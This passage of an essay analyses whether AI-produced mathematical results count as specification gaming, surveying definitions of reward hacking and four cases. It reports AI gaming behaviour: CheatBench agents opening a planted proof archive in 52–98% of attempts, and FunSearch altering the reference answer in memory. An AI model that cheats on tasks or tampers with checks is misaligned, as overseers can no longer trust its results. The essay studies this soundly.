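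Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the September declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He looked at the gaps between successive cubes (1, 7, 19, 37 and so on) and found that the differences between those gaps (6, 12, 18) rise by 6 each time. This did not prove the theorem, but he understood the topic much better when he later studied it.

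He disagrees with the declaration about which goal is primary. Some mathematicians work on problems in order to understand, but others, including him, lean towards valuing understanding as a way to solve problems. He didn't want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. For them a solution is closer to being the goal than a proxy for it, although they presumably also want to solve the problem themselves, which they don't get to do when a machine finds the proof.

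Proofs and Prompts published two other replies in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind pointed out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, so he regards machine-checked proofs as another tool. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that mathematics is about understanding, but wrote that universities and journals had rewarded output for decades and that it would be strange to "blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient at producing it". If Doğan is right, AI has sped up a shift toward output that universities and journals began. The rise in the number of authors with ten or more papers in eight months fits his account.

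Neither declaration measures any of this. The Leiden Declaration refers to risks, and the medallists write that the mass production of true-or-false statements "could destroy fertile ground". Some mathematicians have tried to change the measure of success. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, a team of mathematicians organized a test called First Proof in response to AI companies' fixation on advanced mathematics as a benchmark. In its second round, the best model got six or seven of ten research questions "basically right". That verdict leaves room for judgement, unlike a check in Lean.

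### False proofs and famous problems

Moving toward exact checks keeps false results from getting through. The Leiden Declaration itself warns that AI produces unreliable arguments that are difficult to tell from correct proofs, and recommends formal verification where appropriate. Most of Aletheia's informal answers that mathematicians graded were fundamentally flawed. By contrast, after AI settled the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, Lean had checked the proof by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up, he told Fortune (2026).

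*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar case for AI in general, arguing that people can safely hand over a task if they can feasibly verify the result, even when they don't understand how the system produced it. Its examples of safe tasks are protein folding and new mathematical proofs. Its warning example is thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. On this view, using AI first where checking is easy is a sensible precaution, and some drift toward such work is desirable.

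AI systems have also settled questions that mathematicians valued long before anyone could check proofs by machine, including the Jacobian conjecture and the Navier–Stokes problem. The latter is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven prize problems. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) remarks that mathematicians themselves had decided those seven should get more attention.

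This is strong evidence against the idea that easy checking draws AI only to unimportant questions. Lean checks proofs of obscure and famous theorems in the same way, so ease of checking can't explain why companies chose the famous ones. Publicity or the problems' importance could explain that choice. Ease of checking better explains results that few people had asked for. In his satire *Why are we even doing all this?*, the physicist Rikab Gambhir (2026) mocked OpenAI's October release as a list of 700 "highly obscure barely-readable facts", though the release also included the new bound on matrix multiplication.

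The famous problems are weaker evidence against the medallists' view, because solving each one means proving a definite statement. The Clay Institute chose that format for its seven prizes in 2000, when no AI company was looking for a benchmark, and offered none of them for a clearer textbook or a useful new definition.

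## Whether these cases are specification gaming

AI safety researchers use the term specification gaming, or reward hacking, when an optimizer satisfies an objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Most of their examples involve a careless reward or a faulty simulator. The term less clearly covers a correct multiplication scheme with large rounding errors or a valid proof of a misstated theorem, and published definitions differ on what counts. The misstated theorem fits most of these definitions, while the other cases fit few or none.

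### What the definitions require

Krakovna and colleagues define gaming by the gap between the literal objective and the intended outcome, and they attribute it to mistakes in specifying the task, not to the learning algorithm. They write that a loophole matters to someone who wants the outcome, but is unimportant to someone who is only testing an algorithm, for whom finding one is even a good sign. They put the flipped Lego block at one end of a spectrum of surprising solutions. At the other end is Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled experts in 2016 and proved pivotal. They concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart.

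Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, had already described programs that meet the stated goal but not its intent. They collected anecdotes about digital evolution, in which a program mutates candidate solutions and keeps the ones that score best. In one, a repair tool made a faulty sorting program return an empty list. In another, a search found a lens system that beat earlier designs by a factor of two and met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Nothing in the anecdote suggests that the score was computed incorrectly, so the lens is an early case similar to the exactly verified proxies. Lehman and colleagues write that in such cases the experimenters had asked for something different from what they thought they were asking for.

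*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel whose authors include Lehman and Krakovna, defines reward hacking as finding "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward", which emphasizes the method. It separates flawed rewards from flawed environments but describes the boundary as fuzzy.

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Let J₁ be the expected proxy reward of a policy, meaning a way of behaving, and J₂ its expected true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

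J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that the proxy prefers one policy and the true reward prefers the other. A tie in either reward doesn't count. They give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A reward for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms can raise it while lowering the true value. A reward for the attic alone is hackable. It prefers cleaning the attic (1 point to 0) to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse (2 to 1). Leaving something out is therefore sometimes safe.

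It is safe only because this robot has a finite list of options. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can also choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, except when either reward is constant. Nearly every practical proxy is hackable by this standard. They say the definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

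*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) identifies actual hacking by applying the definition to two moments in a training run. Hacking occurs between them if the proxy rises and the true reward falls. In its experiments, a faulty checker accepted some wrong answers from the start of every run. When the initial share of such hacks was 0.5, acceptance rose and correctness fell throughout. When it was 0.1, both rose, so no reward hacking took place under this definition, even though the checker was still accepting wrong answers from the model.

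Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead define hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy correlates with the true reward. Hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short commutes. A program that maximized it made the cars it controlled block the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway flowed freely, and the true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,000. A policy with mediocre results isn't hacking if it earns at least as much true reward as the base policy. Maximizing the exact opposite of the true reward doesn't count either, since nobody would have chosen that as a proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it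 as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

The two tests can give different results. In the earlier example, two attributes share a budget of 10, the proxy is x, and the true value is √x + √y. A search from (4, 4), worth 4.00, reaches (6, 4), worth 4.45, and then (8, 2), worth 4.24. The last step is hacking when compared with the previous result, because x rose and the value fell, but not when compared with the starting point, because the value is still above 4.00. The search counts as hacking under both tests only once it goes past (9, 1), where the value drops below 4.00.

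Whether flipping the block counts as hacking also depends on the base policy. Suppose that stacking the Lego blocks is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. Flipping the block is hacking when compared with a clumsy robot that succeeds one time in ten, but if the base robot never succeeds, the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues doesn't apply, because nothing can correlate with a value that never varies.

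All of these definitions concern what an optimizer achieves. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that people also use the term for what it calls task gaming, where a model cheats on a task given to it in a prompt. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured task gaming in *CheatBench*. They count an act as cheating if it breaks an expectation of honest work that the assignment states or implies, so the same act can be cheating in one assignment and legitimate in another. In one task, an agent has to prove an open conjecture independently, and a background page links to a planted archive with a claimed proof. Opening the archive is cheating, although a person who only wanted a proof might be glad the agent did it. The nine agents they tested cheated in 52% to 98% of their attempts at mathematical research. If the planted proof were valid, Lean would accept it from a cheating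 agent as readily as from an honest one, because an exact check doesn't test how a result was obtained.

### The argument that exactly verified results are gaming

One can put the case for calling them gaming in four lines.

1. A result is gaming if it meets the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome.
2. Exactly verified results meet their literal objective.
3. They miss part of what their designers intended.
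4. So they are gaming.

The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands. The definition covers results that don't achieve the intended outcome, but the argument shows only that these results miss part of it. The red Lego block never ended up on the blue one, whereas a scheme with mediocre coefficients still multiplies matrices with 48 products. If missing any part of what the designers wanted were enough, every success with an incomplete objective would be gaming, including most successes in engineering. The argument works only if the missing part is important enough to spoil the result, which has to be judged case by case.

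It is hard to dispute that the results meet their literal objective where a computer has checked them, though sorting is a partial exception because the objective for some routines included a measured time. It is much harder to say what the designers intended beyond what they wrote. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines intent broadly, including requirements the user never stated, constraints the user assumed and alternatives the user silently rejected. On this view, an agent that follows the prompt to the letter but goes against any of these is hacking the reward.

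This seems right for the 20-metre lens, since nobody should have to write down that a lens must fit in a room. But it also lets critics treat anything people later wish they had asked for as part of the original intent. A stricter test is whether the designers would have rejected the result on sight. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that learned to control the plasma in a fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable partly by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. This put mechanical strain on the machine, and the physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again. By contrast, nobody rejected the first 48-product scheme that used no complex numbers.

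Designers also often know that their objective is a proxy and say so, as AlphaTensor's did when they wrote that they had not considered numerical stability. An optimizer can still exploit a proxy that everyone knows to be one, although the account of Lehman and colleagues would seem to exclude such cases from gaming because the designers were not mistaken about what they had asked for. In the computer game NetHack, players ultimately aim to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that they learn nothing if only success is rewarded, so researchers commonly use the game's score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the entrance and killed monsters repeatedly. Dharna and colleagues treat this as reward hacking, and I don't think the deliberate choice of a proxy is a reason to disagree.

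 Announcing that an objective is a proxy protects readers, who can see what the score leaves out, but it doesn't restrain the search.

The definitions also differ on whether the result must be worse than what it replaced. Laidlaw and colleagues require this, but Krakovna and colleagues count the flipped block as specification gaming even though it leaves the owner no worse off than an untouched one.

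*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that hacking requires both a score with missing information and an optimizer that can exploit what is missing. The optimizer need not represent the flaw, because repeatedly keeping the highest scores can be enough to exploit it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that optimizers end up exploiting what a proxy fails to measure because high scores are easier to reach that way.

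This suggests asking whether the omission made the score easier to get. It clearly did in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent scored about 20% more than human players by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, without finishing the race. The reactor program's extra coils likewise helped to hold the plasma. But a search for a scheme with fewer products gains nothing by returning one with large rounding error, so it neglects accuracy without exploiting the omission.

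*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) has the broadest definition and lists "under-investment in unmeasured quality dimensions" as a form of reward hacking, but it still requires that the score improve through exploiting an omission or an artifact. As a test, it proposes closing the loophole and checking whether the behaviour persists.

### Verdicts on four cases

The first 48-product scheme without complex numbers has a growth factor 1.5 times that of a later version. Dumas and colleagues closed this loophole by choosing among such schemes for accuracy, which reduced the error and kept the 48 products, so the record never depended on ignoring accuracy. In their tests on random matrices, even the first version had smaller errors than Strassen's scheme, which it replaced, though a scheme with far worse coefficients could have larger ones.

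AlphaDev's routines cut the time to sort five floats by 71% on an Intel Skylake processor but made sorting 262,144 floats 1.2% slower. If the true reward is the speed of that large sort, it fell while the score rose, which is hacking by both formal tests. If the true reward is the average speed of the nine large sorts that the team timed, it rose, because seven of them got faster. The average seems fairer for a general-purpose library, because a critic with enough processors and data types to choose from could find a setting where almost any change to a library does harm.

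FunSearch's cap set of 512 points was a record in dimension 8, but it did not improve the best lower bound on the growth rate, which stood at 2.2180. After a search in dimension 8 returns m points, the bound is the larger of 2.2180 and m^(1/8). This value never falls as m rises, so size in dimension 8 is an unhackable proxy for the bound when comparing individual cap sets. However, an unhackable proxy is only guaranteed to do no harm. This one is useless for sets of fewer than 586 points, because they all leave the bound at 2.2180.

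Dharna and colleagues discuss the cap sets as a scientific discovery. In the same passage, Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, describes behavior by the system that he does consider reward hacking. Some programs returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones. FunSearch also found the correct answer used for comparison in the computer's memory and altered it to make the task easier. So a mathematical condition can be exact while the code that tests it is exploitable. This problem doesn't affect the 512 points, because anyone can check them again with a different program.

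Aristotle's proof settled the easy version of Problem 124, in which Erdős had left out a hypothesis. The omission made the score easier to get, and the proof fails once someone restores the hypothesis. If Erdős meant the harder version, the proof also missed the intended outcome. Whether the true value fell is less obvious. A proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof only if it misleads people, for example into abandoning the harder problem. Thomas Bloom explained the difference between the two versions on the day the result came out.

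Aristotle could not have cheated in the sense of Phan and colleagues, though, because it received one statement and proved it, with no honest alternative to choose instead. If exploitation happens anywhere, it happens when people run a prover on hundreds of statements and it solves the misstated ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* would allow for that, since it treats selection as a form of optimization.

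The table has one column for the formal tests of Skalse and colleagues and of Laidlaw and colleagues because the two tests are equivalent when there are only an old result and a new one to compare.

| Case | Missed the intended outcome (Krakovna and colleagues) | Designers mistaken about what they asked for (Lehman and colleagues) | Score rose and value fell (Skalse and colleagues; Laidlaw and colleagues) | Omission made the score easier to get |
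|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate 48-product scheme | Only if they required high accuracy | No | No, on random matrices | No |
| Slower sort of floats | No, for the library as a whole | No | Yes for that sort, no for the average | No evidence of it |
| Cap set in dimension 8 | No, the record was a goal in itself | No | No | No |
| Proof of Problem 124 | Yes, if Erdős meant the harder version | Yes, on the same condition | Only if it misleads people | Yes |

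### The research programme as the optimizer

Another argument is that the searches did nothing wrong and the people who chose their objectives are at fault, so the gaming happened one level up. In 2018, Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished three specifications of a system, which help explain what "one level up" means. The ideal specification describes what the designers really want, the design specification is the objective they write down, and the revealed specification is the objective one would infer from what the system does.

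CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning* explains the same three levels and gives language models as an example of a useful proxy. Developers want a model that responds sensibly to any text, but they specify one that predicts the next word. This works well, though far from perfectly. A failure can arise between what the developers want and what they specify, or between what they specify and what the model does. Exact checks greatly narrow the second gap, because a scheme that passes has the stated number of products. Most of what goes wrong in the four cases comes from the first gap, which people create when they choose what to specify.

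One can now apply the distinction to those people.

| | Search program | Research programme |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal specification | Fast and accurate matrix multiplication | Better software, or a better understanding of the subject |
| Design specification | As few products as possible | Verified records, which bring publications, funding and publicity |
| Revealed specification | What the returned schemes have in common | What the group's choices of objective have in common |

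The search objective is a specification in the left-hand column, but in the right-hand column the optimizer chooses it. "Gaming one level up" therefore means that a research group chooses objectives that earn it verified records without delivering what the records were supposed to represent.

Organizations can game specifications too. Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant quote its original form, in which a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. LawAI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* applies the three specifications to legal rules and discusses proxies in AI regulation, such as thresholds for computing power.

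No one in the group has to intend it, either. If funders support the groups that produce records, and those groups grow while others shrink, a field can move toward objectives that yield records even though every researcher in it chose a topic for good reasons. Here selection again acts, but on research groups instead of programs. This makes the argument harder to dismiss, but supporting it would now require showing that such selection is taking place and that the field delivers less of what people wanted as a result. The existing studies of how AI affects the choice of research topics can't show either.

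Evidence of specification gaming by a single group would show that the group had a better objective available, passed it over because it was harder to score, and still took credit for achieving the goal. The groups behind the four cases mostly did the opposite. AlphaTensor's designers ran further searches aimed at speed, FunSearch's designers ran further searches aimed at the growth rate, and AlphaDev's designers themselves published the slowdown for floats.

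### Whether a group can game its own objective

In the examples of universities and legal rules, one party sets the measure and another exploits it. Research groups often set their own objectives and are free to change them, so it may seem that they cannot cheat on those objectives.

People often game targets they set for themselves. Someone who resolves to walk 10,000 steps a day, for example, might shake the phone to reach the number. This is gaming because the target served a further purpose, staying healthy, which the walker still has. A mathematician who wants to know how large cap sets in dimension 8 can be, and finds a larger one, has not gamed anything, because the target served no further purpose.

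A group's purpose can also change. A group that set out to speed up software may come to find small multiplication schemes interesting for their own sake, and outsiders can't easily tell this apart from gaming. The group can even wait until it has seen the result to decide what the objective was for. A statement of purpose that it wrote beforehand would be better evidence than anything it says later.

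The members of a group can also want different things. The engineers may want a faster library, a manager may want a headline, and the company may reward both of them for the headline. If the engineers then choose an easy record, they are responding to somebody else's measure, much like the teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Much of what looks like a group gaming its own objective may be the ordinary case of some members gaming measures set by others.

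Three other descriptions are possible, and each assumes less than gaming does. One is misspecification, which means only that an objective differs from what people wanted, regardless of anyone's motives or whether an optimizer took advantage of the difference. It fits Problem 124 well, because the mistake was already in the source and the remedy is to correct the statement.

The multiplication count is better described as an honest simplification. Its users had a good reason to choose it, since the product count sets the exponent, and they said what it left out. Skalse and colleagues use "simplification" in a stricter technical sense, for a proxy that may treat unequal outcomes as equal but never reverses their order. The multiplication count fails that standard because it ranks 48 products with terrible coefficients above 49 with good ones, so it is hackable even though its users were honest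 about it.

People can overclaim about a result even when the search and its objective were sound. Examples are the AlphaDev team's generous summary of its gains on large arrays, and Chen and Jiang's remark that FunSearch had solved the cap set problem. Readers can detect overclaiming by comparing the announcement with the numbers, without a theory of optimization or guesses about intent, and it can be fixed by correcting the announcement without changing the objective.

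Announcements are also the best place to look for gaming by a research group, because a group that wants credit for faster software but has only a lower multiplication count must present the lower count as a gain in speed.
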